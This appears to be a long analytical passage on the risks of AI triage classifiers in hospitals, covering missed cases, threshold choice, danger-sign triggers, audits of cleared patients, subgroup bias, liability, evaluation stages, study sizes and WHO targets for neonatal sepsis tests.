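Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, give formulas for the average wait in a queue with AI triage. If a single radiologist takes 30 minutes per scan on average and is busy 80% of the time, a scan waits 120 minutes on average without software. If the software flags a fifth of all scans, flagged scans wait 29 minutes on average and the others 143. A patient whose brain haemorrhage the software misses therefore waits 23 minutes longer than with no software, and 114 minutes longer than if the scan had been flagged. If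 the radiologist is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 570 minutes without software, 35 for flagged scans and 704 for the others, so a patient with a missed haemorrhage waits over two hours longer than with no software.

Patients also lose out if the software does not look for their disease. In simulations by Mastrianni and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, software for two kinds of stroke substantially delayed patients with a third kind, subarachnoid haemorrhage. A ward that triages only for tetanus severity could similarly delay a tetanus patient who has pneumonia.

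Prioritizing X-rays with AI can shorten the average wait but lengthen the longest one. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, simulated about a million chest X-rays using arrival and reporting times from a Hamburg hospital. For a collapsed lung, the average time to a report fell from 80 to 36 minutes, but the longest rose from about 15 hours to nearly 20, because the software missed some cases and put them at the back of the queue. The longest time comes from one case among tens of thousands simulated, so its exact size means little.

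There is less evidence from real hospitals. In *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024), Agarwal, Wood and colleagues found only two adequately validated studies in which software reordered the queue for head scans. In one, the median time to a report for non-urgent scans that the software flagged fell from 512 minutes to 19. The software missed 26 of 86 haemorrhages in that study and 205 of 1,760 in the other, but neither study measured how long those patients waited or whether the delay harmed them.

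The delay may be small where the benefit is also small, because software that barely reorders the queue can't push any patient far back. *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, the larger of the two studies, found no significant time saving for emergency scans. AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?* describes a prospective study from Maryland that also found no improvement in report times.

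### Choosing the threshold from a tolerable miss rate

The cheapest safeguard is to decide how many misses are tolerable before choosing the threshold. If m is the largest acceptable share of severe cases among cleared patients, rearranging the earlier formulas gives the sensitivity that the classifier needs:

required Se = 1 − m(1 − p)Sp / [p(1 − m)]

The loosest limit that specialists proposed for blood-clot studies is m = 2%. If the classifier must meet that limit and lowering the threshold has cut its specificity to 50%, it needs a sensitivity of about 81% at 5% prevalence. It needs 95% at 16% prevalence, the share of the Vietnamese patients who arrived with severe disease, and 99% at 50% prevalence.

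Small studies can't establish that a threshold reaches such figures. Even if a new threshold flagged all seven severe recordings in the tetanus test set, the classifier could still miss up to 35% of severe patients, at 95% confidence. Showing a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence would take 59 severe patients, all of them flagged.

Hospitals also have to choose which measure of missed cases to use. Kigo, Kamau and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of a paediatric Smart triage model*, tested the Smart Triage score at two Kenyan hospitals, Mbagathi and Kiambu, with the same 8% cut-off. At each hospital, 1.6% of the cleared children were ill enough to need admission. Sensitivity was 93% at Mbagathi but 81% at Kiambu, where fewer of the children who came were seriously ill. A parent whose child has been cleared would care about the 1.6%, while a paediatrician asking how many sick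 children the system catches would care about sensitivity.

A lower threshold takes more staff time. When Kigo and colleagues recalibrated the score for Kiambu and chose a new cut-off, the hospital missed 18 of 112 sick children instead of 21, but had to move 171 more children out of the non-urgent group, or 57 for each extra sick child found. In the Hamburg simulation, a lower threshold lengthened the longest wait for a collapsed lung from 1,178 to 1,293 minutes, because more false alarms went ahead of the remaining missed cases.

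Some misses are also more dangerous than others. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments* (Abdalhalim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a German study of a symptom app that rated 8.9% of patients as less urgent than the hospital's triage scale did, but gave potentially hazardous advice in 5.3% of cases. A limit on dangerous misses would be more useful than a limit on all misses, but doctors would first have to agree on which ones are dangerous.

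### Danger signs that override the score

A danger-sign trigger is a fixed clinical rule that flags a patient whatever the model's score. In models that add up many inputs, several normal measurements can outweigh one alarming sign, and the trigger protects against this. It also covers emergencies too rare for the model to have learned from.

Smart Triage has two sets of triggers, mostly taken from WHO's triage guideline for children. A child goes straight into the emergency group if they are unresponsive, convulsing, in shock, severely dehydrated, badly injured or in severe pain, if their breathing is blocked or absent, or if their lips or tongue are blue. So does a child with a heart rate below 45 or an oxygen level below 90%. Milder signs, such as a burn, poisoning, a temperature above 40°C or a very thin upper arm, put a child in at least the middle group.

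Kamau, Kigo and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison between the Smart Triage model and the Emergency Triage Assessment*, applied these rules to 5,618 children at the same two Kenyan hospitals, 49 of whom died. The score alone put 25 of the 49 in the emergency group, the same number as the WHO guideline did. The score and triggers together put 39 in the emergency group and none in the non-urgent group.

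The triggers also made the emergency group much larger. With them, Smart Triage classed 20.8% of children as emergencies, compared with 9.2% under the WHO guideline. In the overlapping sample that Kigo and colleagues studied, the score alone classed about 12% as emergencies. The triggers therefore added roughly 35 emergencies for each additional child they caught who later died. That seems worthwhile if it means 35 quick examinations, but not if emergencies fill the only treatment room.

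The comparison also favours the triggers, because any rule that flags more children will catch more of those who die. A fairer test would be to lower the model's threshold until the score alone classed 21% of children as emergencies, then count the deaths in that group. The triggers might still catch more deaths, since they add information that the nine inputs lack, such as convulsions.

For tetanus, a ward could write its own triggers, such as throat spasms, noisy breathing, an oxygen level below 90% or a very short time between first symptom and admission. Nobody has tested such a list alongside the heart-trace classifier. It would cost little, because a nurse can check every item in a minute or two and a patient who meets one doesn't need the patch. But triggers only find patients who already show signs, so they would miss a patient who looks well but develops severe spasms on day 4.

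### A middle band, and refusing to score

A hospital can set two thresholds instead of one. The model flags patients who score above the upper threshold and clears those below the lower one, and a clinician examines everyone in between. Clinicians then spend their limited time on the patients whose classification is least certain.

In Smart Triage, the yellow group catches sick children whom the red group misses. At Mbagathi, the red group contained 136 of the 226 children who needed admission, so the red threshold alone would have missed 90. Another 73 were in the yellow group, which left 17 missed cases. The yellow group also included 40% of all children, so clinicians had to examine 14 yellow children promptly for each one who needed admission.

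A very cautious band can eliminate the savings from triage. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) used conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers wide enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. Images without a confident answer go to a specialist. The system may have missed only 12 of 1,523 X-rays with a critical problem (0.8%), but it sent 90.4% of all images to specialists and cleared none. The paper calls this appropriate conservatism, but for a hospital with one radiologist it would be almost the same as having no classifier.

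Software can also withhold a score when a patient's signal is too poor to read. Two radiologists interviewed for *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021) suggested that software should sometimes not show its low-confidence predictions. But a model's confidence is an unreliable guide to whether its data are usable, because a network can be very confident about a trace that is mostly noise. It is safer to check the signal itself, for example by checking whether the heartbeats are visible. A similar check can reject outdated laboratory results, which made the Bern model's scores falsely reassuring.

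Withholding a score helps only if staff then take a definite action. A nurse might reattach the patch and, if the second recording also fails, treat the patient as flagged. About a quarter of the Vietnamese patch recordings were unusable. If the same share were unusable in the ward of 100 patients and every second attempt failed, 25 patients would have no score and the classifier would clear about 39 of the other 75, freeing 39 monitors instead of 51. It would also miss about seven severe patients instead of nine, because it would clear fewer people.

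### Scoring again

Repeating the score may catch severe patients whom the first reading missed. If each reading has sensitivity Se and the errors are independent, the share of severe patients missed by all k readings is (1 − Se)^k. With a sensitivity of 0.82, that share is 18% after one reading, 3.2% after two and 0.6% after three.

If the same patients look mild in every recording, extra readings won't catch any of the missed patients. The truth probably lies between these extremes. The next table adds a case in which half of the patients missed at first are missed in every reading, while the other misses are random. In the table, one flag in any reading is enough for a patient to get a monitor.

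| Readings | Missed, errors independent | Missed, half of them permanently | Missed, same patients every time | False alarms, errors independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 9 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 9 | 19.3 |

These are numbers of patients on the ward with 50 severe and 50 milder cases. In the middle case, almost all of the benefit comes from the second reading, and a third is hardly worth the nurse's time. When readings are independent, each extra one is also another chance of a false alarm, and after three the ward would flag 19 of the 50 milder patients.

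A hospital can find out which column applies to it by recording about 60 severe patients twice, a few hours apart, and counting how many of those missed the first time are missed again. If most are missed again, a different measurement will help more than another reading from the same sensor. For example, a nurse who asks about swallowing makes different mistakes from a network that analyses heart traces.

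A better reason for repeated scoring in tetanus is that many patients become severely ill only after admission. A classifier that detects present severity could correctly classify all of them as not severe on the first day, so only a later reading could find them. This requires patients to keep wearing the patch or have it put back on every day.

### A minimum for every cleared patient

The safeguards described so far are meant to prevent or correct wrong scores. When they fail, a minimum level of care limits the harm because every cleared patient receives it regardless of score.

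In a queue, the minimum protection for missed cases is a limit on waiting. Baltruschat and colleagues simulated a limit that moved any X-ray to the front once it had waited too long. It cut the longest time to a report for a collapsed lung from 1,178 to 979 minutes, while the average rose only from 36 to 39 minutes. The longest time was still above the 890 minutes without triage software, probably because many overdue scans reached the front together at busy times.

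A ward needs at least a schedule of checks to catch missed cases. Spending five minutes with each of the 51 cleared patients every four hours would take more than 25 hours of nursing a day, which is more than one nurse working around the clock. Checks every eight hours would halve the work but double the average time before a nurse notices that a patient has worsened, from two hours to four. Either interval is too long for a patient whose spasms stop their breathing.

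So the minimum for tetanus would have to include a way to watch patients between visits, such as a cheap oximeter with an audible alarm, a bed within sight of the nurses' station, or a relative who knows what to watch for. The ward would also need suction, oxygen and sedatives within reach. A hospital that can't provide these should probably not move tetanus patients out of intensive care when the classifier clears them, however good it is. It could still use the classifier to decide which patients in the unit get the better monitors.

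### Doctors who can overrule the score

Most hospitals rely on clinicians to catch a model's mistakes, which works only if clinicians keep looking for them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice and discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because the system gave no prompt. A missed case in triage can lead to an error of omission because no alarm draws a nurse's attention to the patient.

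In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The comparison exaggerates the harm, since correct suggestions probably helped the readers, and 12 of the last 40 suggestions were wrong, a higher rate than most products would have. The results still strongly suggest that experts abandoned their own judgement.

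*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, another 2026 review, describes a simulation in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that junior staff are more susceptible, that people defer more when advice is hard to check, and that explanations from the software don't reliably help. These findings all count against the chest patch, since a nurse can't check a spectrogram and the staff on duty at night in a poor hospital are often the most junior.

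Radiologists describe themselves as much more sceptical. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, only 3.1% said they trusted the software when it conflicted with their first impression. They may overestimate their independence, or they may be more independent than the mammogram readers because they formed a first impression before considering the software's answer.

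This suggests asking the doctor to commit to a judgement before seeing the score. In the Maastricht trial, doctors saw the score after making a plan, and it changed almost nothing, so a ward that does this also needs a rule for combining the two opinions. One option is to monitor a patient if either the doctor or the classifier flags them. If the doctors were as accurate as the Ghanaian trainees and their errors were independent of the classifier's, this rule would miss four of the 50 severe patients instead of nine, and false alarms would rise from about seven to 14. The true gain would be smaller, since doctors and classifiers probably both tend to miss severe patients who don't look ill.

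The rule lets a doctor raise any patient's priority alone. Lowering it should be harder, for example by requiring a second clinician's agreement, because nobody may look at that patient again for hours. When monitors are scarce, raising one patient's priority takes a monitor from another, so the ward also needs to record who lost it.

### Auditing cleared patients

A hospital needs to know how many patients it misses to improve its safeguards, but ordinary records will undercount them because of verification bias. If only flagged patients get the reference test, staff learn about a missed case only when the patient becomes visibly ill.

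A classifier looks more accurate when staff watch cleared patients less closely, because they find fewer of the cases it missed. On the ward with 50 severe patients, the classifier flags 41 and misses nine. Suppose staff notice three of the nine, while the others recover unrecognised or die of what looks like something else. The recorded sensitivity would be 93% (41 of 44 known severe patients) instead of 82% (41 of 50). The recorded share of cleared patients with severe disease would be about 6% instead of 17%.

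Published studies have the same gap. *Clinical Impact of an AI Decision Support System* checked the software's alarms on head scans against radiologists' final reports, but did not check the 2,018 scans that the software had passed as normal. Its results therefore show how many alarms were correct, but not how many haemorrhages the software missed.

A hospital can find some missed cases and estimate the total by giving the reference test to a random sample of the patients the classifier cleared. The sample must be random because doctors who choose whom to test may overestimate the miss rate by picking patients who look ill, or underestimate it by picking those who are easy to test. If the hospital tests a random fifth of cleared patients, it multiplies the number of severe cases found by five to estimate the total missed.

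If an audit of 300 cleared patients finds no severe cases, the true rate of severe cases among cleared patients is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This is because, if a share r of cleared patients is severe, the chance of finding none among 300 is (1 − r) to the power 300, which drops below 5% when r exceeds about 1%. For any audit that finds no severe cases, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of patients audited. The limit is higher if the audit finds severe cases.

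| Severe cases found among 300 audited | True rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

If a classifier with the accuracy reported for tetanus were used on a ward where 5% of patients are severe cases, 1.1% of the patients it cleared would be severely ill. An audit of 300 cleared patients would find about three of these cases on average, and would find none about one time in 28. A hospital that requires 95% confidence that no more than 1% of cleared patients are severely ill will usually need a better classifier or a larger audit.

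The audit uses up some of the reference tests that triage saves. If the ward assesses 1,000 patients and 5% are severe, the classifier avoids 817 reference tests. Auditing 300 of the cleared patients uses 37% of that saving and leaves 517. In a hospital that assesses 5,000 patients, the same audit would use only 7%, because the number of patients to audit depends on the precision wanted and hardly at all on how many the hospital assesses. Small hospitals would do better to pool their audits, provided they use the same device and threshold on similar patients.

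The tetanus unit in Ho Chi Minh City would struggle to audit 300 cleared patients. It admits about 300 patients a year, and the classifier would clear between 150 and 220 of them, depending on whether it aims to detect disease that is already severe or to predict it. Even if the unit audited every cleared patient, and so saved nothing, auditing 300 would take between 16 months and two years.

Where tests are scarce, the audit also takes them from patients who are more likely to need them. On the ward with 5% prevalence, 300 tests would find about 67 severe cases among flagged patients but only about three in the audit. The audit is hard to justify while flagged patients are still waiting for tests. The hospital could instead do most of the audit before the classifier goes live, when every patient still gets usual care, or follow up cleared patients by telephone, as the Smart Triage team did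 after seven days. A call is a cruder check than a test, but it finds deaths and readmissions, the misses that matter most.

A smaller audit should continue afterwards, because the miss rate changes with the season, the patients and the equipment. The hospital can sample more heavily among patients who scored just below the threshold, where most misses are likely to be, and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It should still audit some patients with very low scores, because a middle band of scores would not catch misses among them.

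### Who gets missed more often

A classifier with an acceptable overall miss rate can still miss too many cases in one group. Zhang, Wiens and colleagues (2024), in *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group*, applied the Smart Triage score to 11,595 children under five at five hospitals in Kenya and Uganda. At the threshold for the non-urgent group, sensitivity was 85% overall but 68% for babies under one month. These babies made up 3.5% of the children but, by these figures, about 22% of the missed cases.

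Zhang and colleagues attribute this to differences in newborns' infections and physiology. When they refitted the model for newborns using the same nine inputs, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.83. The new version still needs testing on other babies, and the outcome was mostly hospital admission, which may partly reflect doctors' caution with newborns. A fixed age rule would be simpler. WHO's guideline treats every infant under two months as at least a priority case, but Smart Triage's triggers don't include age. Adding this rule would move at most 8% of the under-fives out of the non-urgent group.

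How often a classifier misses a disease also varies with the disease's form and stage. AuntMinnie's *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow* describes software with a negative predictive value of 97.8% that detected only 80% of subarachnoid haemorrhages and 69.2% of subdural ones. The researchers warned of a "false sense of security". The tetanus classifier probably also misses more cases early in the disease, before patients need a ventilator.

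Skin colour can affect the accuracy of pulse-based sensors. An oximeter shines light through the skin and estimates oxygen from how much the blood absorbs, but melanin absorbs light too. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples from American hospital patients. When the oximeter showed 92 to 96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of readings from White patients. At these readings, the oximeter was about three times as likely to miss dangerously low oxygen in Black patients.

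For Smart Triage, this affects the fixed trigger more than the score. The model learned its weights from children in Uganda, so they already account for the average error in those children's readings. The 90% trigger came from a guideline and doesn't correct for that error, so it probably misses some children whose true oxygen level is below 90%. Raising the trigger to 92% would catch more of them but also flag more healthy children. A model trained on lighter-skinned patients and then used in Uganda would have the same kind of error in its score.

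The dengue sensor and the pulse-based tetanus model also depend on light, and both come from a single hospital in Vietnam, so their accuracy in people with much darker skin is unknown. If melanin weakens the signal, a rule against scoring poor signals could leave darker-skinned patients without a score more often. The chest patch avoids this problem because it measures the heart's electrical signals.

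Differences between men and women are harder to assess with current data. The Bern model was less accurate in women, and the Vietnamese pilot included only one woman. Each group needs its own audit and enough severe cases for its own estimate. Auditing four groups to the same precision takes 1,200 tests instead of 300, which few poor hospitals can afford. A reasonable compromise is to audit the highest-risk group first, such as newborns, and use triggers for groups too small to audit.

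### Who answers for a miss

Many hospitals hold the clinician responsible because the software only advises and a person decides. This keeps one identifiable person in charge of each patient and gives that person a reason to look carefully. It suits a radiologist who has the scan on the screen, but it suits a nurse much less well if the nurse sees only the word "cleared", can't check the heart trace, and has 30 other patients. The experiments on automation bias also show that following wrong advice is predictable, even among experts, so blaming one nurse would not make the next miss any less likely.

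One reason to hold the hospital responsible for missed cases is that it chose the threshold. Managers who deploy the tetanus classifier on a ward with 50 severe patients can predict that it will miss about nine. They also decide how often nurses check cleared patients, whether anyone audits them, and whether a doctor is available for the middle band. Misses are therefore a foreseeable result of policy, much like a long waiting list. The objection is that a poor public hospital may have adopted the classifier because it had too few monitors. Heavy liability could push it back to allocating them first come, first served, which may miss more patients with no one answerable for them.

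Developers control things that neither doctors nor hospitals can see, such as the training data, software updates and tests on subgroups. They should be held responsible for a sensitivity figure that was inflated because the same patients appeared in the training and test data, or for a known weakness in newborns that they did not disclose. They have a fair defence if a hospital changes the threshold or uses the device on patients it was not built for. In poorer countries, the developer may be a foreign company or a university team with no local office or insurance, so a family with a good claim may have nobody to sue.

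Some misses are nobody's fault. The model worked as described, the hospital followed its plan, and the nurse did the scheduled checks, but the patient was among the 1% that everyone had agreed could be missed. A compensation fund that pays without proof of fault would treat the patient's family better than a lawsuit. It would need money that many health ministries don't have, and it could weaken the incentive to reduce misses unless hospitals also had to report them.

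Responsibility for a missed case should probably fall on those who had control over what went wrong. The hospital would answer first, because it sets the trade-off between missing cases and using scarce tests and monitoring, and because it holds the records. The developer would answer for what it claimed and concealed about the model, and the clinician for ignoring signs that were visible at the bedside. Without a log that includes the scores of cleared patients, nobody can tell whether the model, the threshold or the staff failed.

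### What patients should be told

People disagree about how much patients need to know in advance. Some argue that hospitals have never asked permission to use a triage scale, and that a classifier is the same kind of tool with more calculation. Others think patients should be able to refuse, because a wrong score could mean they miss a test or monitoring. Asking each patient is often impractical. In the study by Kamau and colleagues, nurses postponed consent for emergency cases until the child was stable. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two of the Ugandan hospitals had permission to skip individual consent because Smart Triage was part of a quality-improvement programme.

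A patient who declines the score still needs a place in the queue, and if declining guaranteed a monitor, patients would have a reason to decline. A workable compromise is a general notice that a computer helps set priorities, plus a right to ask for a clinician's assessment, though this right means little unless a clinician is available.

Cleared patients need more specific information, which may protect them better than any consent form. Staff can explain that a low score means "less urgent for now" and does not rule out serious illness, then tell the family which signs to report to the desk. For tetanus, those would include trouble swallowing, noisy breathing and spasms that come closer together. In many poor hospitals a relative sits at the bedside all day and is likely to notice these signs before a nurse does. If staff say the patient is "fine", that relative may stop watching, and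 there may be no one else to notice the patient getting worse.

If the classifier misses someone, the hospital should tell the family that the classifier cleared the patient and what staff did next, even if it fears complaints or a loss of trust in the system. Relatives who saw the green lanyard will already know that somebody judged the patient not to be urgent, and without this explanation they may blame the nurse who handed it to them.

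## What should be shown before deployment

A hospital has to know how often low scores are wrong on its own wards before staff can tell a family how much a low score means. It makes sense to start with evidence that is cheap to collect and puts nobody at risk, and to go further only while the results justify it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a review of AI for heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages of evidence, from retrospective development to surveillance after deployment. The table adapts that order to a hospital short of monitors.

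| Stage | Question | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Past records, split by patient | Could the classifier work on this hospital's patients? | The whole confidence interval for sensitivity lies below the level needed, or a simple rule does as well |
| Silent evaluation, with the reference test for everyone | Does it work on live data? | Sensitivity is not high enough after the planned number of cases, or too many patients have no usable score |
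| Supervised use with danger-sign triggers | Do staff use the scores sensibly? | Staff ignore flags or check cleared patients less often |
| Trial or staggered roll-out | Are patients better off? | Staff notice severe illness later, more patients die, or monitors don't reach sicker patients |
| Continued audit | Does it still work? | The miss rate passes the agreed limit |

### What each stage involves

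Rejecting a classifier on past records takes far fewer patients than approving it. Suppose a ward needs a sensitivity of at least 90%. If the classifier misses five of the first 20 severe patients, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 53% to 89%, and the ward can reject it. Approving it takes well over 100 severe patients. The hospital should also test the simplest alternative on the same records, which for tetanus could be the time from first symptom to admission.

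The developers should freeze the model before a silent evaluation. Silent evaluations can also settle the threshold and test whether the tool fits the ward's work, according to *Artificial intelligence in context*, a commentary by researchers developing guidance for such studies. These evaluations are still uncommon, and *STEP* (2026) cites a scoping review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists for running them, so a hospital should write down its threshold, number of cases and stopping rule before it starts.

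Giving every patient in the study the reference test is hard, because a hospital that needs triage doesn't have enough tests. It could borrow monitors for the study or run the study in its best-equipped unit, though patients there may be sicker than those on a normal ward. It could also test every flagged patient but only a random sample of the cleared ones, which would make the estimate less precise. If the model gives a patient a very high score, a doctor not involved in the patient's care should review the case, as in the Vietnamese pilot.

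During supervised use, staff see the scores, but patients the classifier clears keep their usual monitoring, so a missed case does little harm. The hospital records how often staff overrule the classifier and whether they visit cleared patients less. It should also count the severely ill patients whom the classifier flagged but the danger-sign triggers did not. If there are hardly any, the ward can use the triggers alone.

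In a staggered roll-out, wards or hospitals switch to the classifier one after another in random order, and those still waiting serve as controls. Every ward eventually gets the tool, which makes the design easier to accept than a trial in which half never get it. The roll-out needs more than four or five wards, because with so few, the best-run ones may happen to switch first.

Audits continue for as long as the classifier is in use, and it should return to silent evaluation after any software update that changes its scores. Repeating a whole trial for each update would be unaffordable. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing patient outcomes from an earlier trial instead. If the new version would have given a patient the same result as the old one, staff would have treated that patient in the same way, so the patient's outcome can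 count towards the new trial. This works only if other care has not changed since the earlier trial.

### How many severe patients a study needs

The number of severe patients needed to estimate a sensitivity Se to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is approximately

n = 1.96² × Se × (1 − Se) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 95% with a margin of error of five percentage points requires 73 patients who have the condition. At 5% prevalence, the hospital has to assess about 1,460 patients to find them.

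This is a minimum, because the formula assumes a symmetrical interval, which is a poor approximation when sensitivity is close to 100%. If the classifier flags 69 of 73 severe patients, a better method gives an interval from 87% to 98%. Showing that sensitivity is above 90% takes about 140 severe patients if the classifier flags 95% of them. A classifier whose true sensitivity is 95% could flag slightly fewer by chance, so a study needs about 240 severe patients to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 90%.

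The table shows how long this would take at the tetanus unit in Ho Chi Minh City, assuming 300 admissions a year, consent from every patient and no unreadable recordings.

| Severe patients needed | All patients, at 5% prevalence | Time, counting anyone who becomes severe | Time, counting only those severe on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 1,460 | 6 months | 19 months |
| 140 | 2,800 | 11 months | 3 years |
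| 240 | 4,800 | 18 months | 5 years |

If a quarter of the recordings are unreadable, as in the earlier study, each of these times would be a third longer. Recruitment may be much slower in practice. The pilot that Noori and colleagues describe recruited 15 patients in 289 days. At that pace, finding 73 would take nearly four years, even if every patient were severely ill.

Few hospitals see as much tetanus as this one. A hospital with 30 cases a year, half of them severe, would need almost five years to find 73 severe patients, and by then it might have replaced the device. Several hospitals could pool their patients, but patients in the same hospital share nurses, devices and habits of care, so each adds a little less information. If every hospital contributes 15 severe patients and 5% of the variation in misses is between hospitals, the number needed rises from 73 to 124. Pooling can also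 hide a hospital where the classifier fails. A hospital that sees no misses in 15 severe patients can rule out only miss rates above 18%.

A longer silent evaluation avoids both problems and mainly requires more time. The remaining option is to make a weaker claim about the classifier. A ward needs the large numbers if it wants to clear patients for a lower level of care, but could manage with about 35 severe patients if it only wants to rank patients for scarce monitors. That is enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within ten percentage points.

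### What researchers have to report

Five checklists cover the studies described so far. They tell researchers what to disclose, and readers can use them to find what is missing.

| Checklist | Kind of study | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building or testing a prediction model | 2024, 27 items |
| STARD-AI | Diagnostic accuracy | 2025, 18 new or modified items added to STARD 2015 |
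| DECIDE-AI | Early, small-scale live use | 2022 |
| SPIRIT-AI | Trial protocols | 2020, 15 extra items |
| CONSORT-AI | Trial reports | 2020, 14 extra items |

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* replaces the 2015 version, which researchers should no longer use. STARD-AI is the newest of these guidelines, and more than 240 people took part in its consensus process (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). The item counts for the two trial checklists come from *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*.

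SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI extend general checklists that have since changed. In *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, Moher, Boutron and colleagues write that SPIRIT 2025 and CONSORT 2025 supersede all earlier versions, and that they plan to contact the developers of extensions about updating them. Until the extensions are updated, a team planning a trial should use the 2025 checklists and add the AI items from the 2020 extensions.

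Following the STARD-AI checklist would have exposed most of the weaknesses in the tetanus study. Researchers must report their intended sample size and how they chose it, how they handled missing and indeterminate results, how patients in the training and test sets compare, and whether the model's outputs are stored and open to audit. Complete reporting doesn't guarantee a good classifier, since a study could follow every item and still report a sensitivity of 60%.

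Compliance is also patchy. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* examined 35 trials and found that reports and protocols consistently lacked details of the input data, an analysis of the tool's errors, and instructions for accessing the tool or its code. A hospital in another country would need all three to judge whether the result applies to it.

### Targets fixed in advance: sepsis in newborns

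Tuberculosis programmes have had accuracy targets for triage since 2014, and there are now targets for newborn sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The early signs in newborns are vague, such as poor feeding or lethargy, and a blood culture takes two or three days. In TRT Afrika's *Grief to hope*, a Nigerian mother said her baby had died by the time the results came.

In August 2025 WHO published a target product profile, a list of minimum and desirable features for a test that does not yet exist. The test is for infants under two months who are neither obviously critically ill nor well enough to go home. Its sensitivity should be at least 90%, and ideally 95%, and its specificity at least 80% in hospitals and 70% elsewhere. WHO wrote the profile for laboratory-type tests, but *Aligning neonatal sepsis triage diagnostics with WHO target product profiles* (Gleeson, Blumel and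 colleagues, 2026) compares a wider range of existing tools with it, including clinical scores and AI.

Existing tools mostly fall short of the targets. The risk score most widely used in American hospitals had a median sensitivity of 81% in studies from low- and middle-income countries. A score based on blood counts reached 84%, but individual studies ranged from 10.5% to 100%. When South African researchers tested five other scores on very small babies, sensitivity ranged from 3% to 74%, and every score did worse than in its developers' original tests. A machine-learning model for newborn units in Zimbabwe does not yet meet the targets.

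Among 22 blood markers and combinations, only two reached 90% sensitivity in the pooled data, and the evidence for both is limited. One, the protein sTREM-1, had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 84% across five studies. A new study's sensitivity would probably fall between 46% and 99.5%, so a hospital that bought the test could not count on 90%.

The evidence gaps are widest where most of the deaths occur. *Clinical prediction models to diagnose neonatal sepsis in low-income and middle-income countries* (Neal, Sturrock and colleagues, 2025) found 82 studies of 44 models. Researchers had tested 34 of the models in only one study each. Four studies took place in WHO's African region, and only one included data from a low-income country.

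The 90% target is useful because WHO set it before anyone had a product to defend, and it is not arbitrary. *Potential Health and Cost Impacts of a Point-of-Care Test for Neonatal Sepsis* (Chevalier, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) modelled 1,000 newborns with suspected sepsis to find out when a test would do more good than harm. At present, all of them get antibiotics at once. With the test, only those with a positive result do, so a missed infection delays treatment. Babies without an infection can leave hospital sooner, which lowers their risk of catching one there.

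A rough calculation from the model's inputs shows that whether a test saves lives can depend on the risk of catching an infection in hospital. Suppose 236 of the 1,000 babies are infected and the test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 80%. It misses 35 infected babies, whose risk of death rises from about 42% to 68%, which means about nine extra deaths. It also spares about 610 uninfected babies antibiotics, which prevents five or six deaths. If 23% of those babies are well enough to go home early and the risk of catching an infection in hospital is 5%, early discharge prevents another two deaths, and the test causes slightly more deaths than it prevents. If the risk is 20%, early discharge prevents about nine deaths, and the test saves lives overall.

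The full model gives the same pattern. Where the risk of hospital infection was 20%, the test reduced deaths at every accuracy that Chevalier and colleagues tried, down to 80% sensitivity and 70% specificity. Outside hospitals, the effect ranged from 70% fewer deaths to 48% more. They recommended a minimum sensitivity of 85% for hospitals, and WHO chose a stricter minimum of 90%.

### Power, repairs and people

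An accurate classifier is useful only if its device works reliably where it is deployed. The Center for Global Development's *NeoTest* (2026), a proposal to fund the development of a newborn sepsis test, includes a profile that closely follows WHO's and is unusually specific about working conditions. The device should run on mains or solar power, with a battery that lasts an eight-hour shift. It should work offline and send its data when a connection returns, tolerate dust and temperatures up to 40°C, and need no more than four hours of training. It should run for at least two years on average before failing, and no more than 5% of results should be inconclusive.

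The tetanus systems would have trouble meeting several of these requirements. About a quarter of the patch recordings were unusable, five times the limit. In the oximeter pilot, a fault in the sensor, the tablet or the laptop could have stopped the system from producing scores. Even if devices meet the two-year minimum, a ward with 20 of them should expect about ten failures a year, so it needs a repair budget, spares and someone who can fit them.

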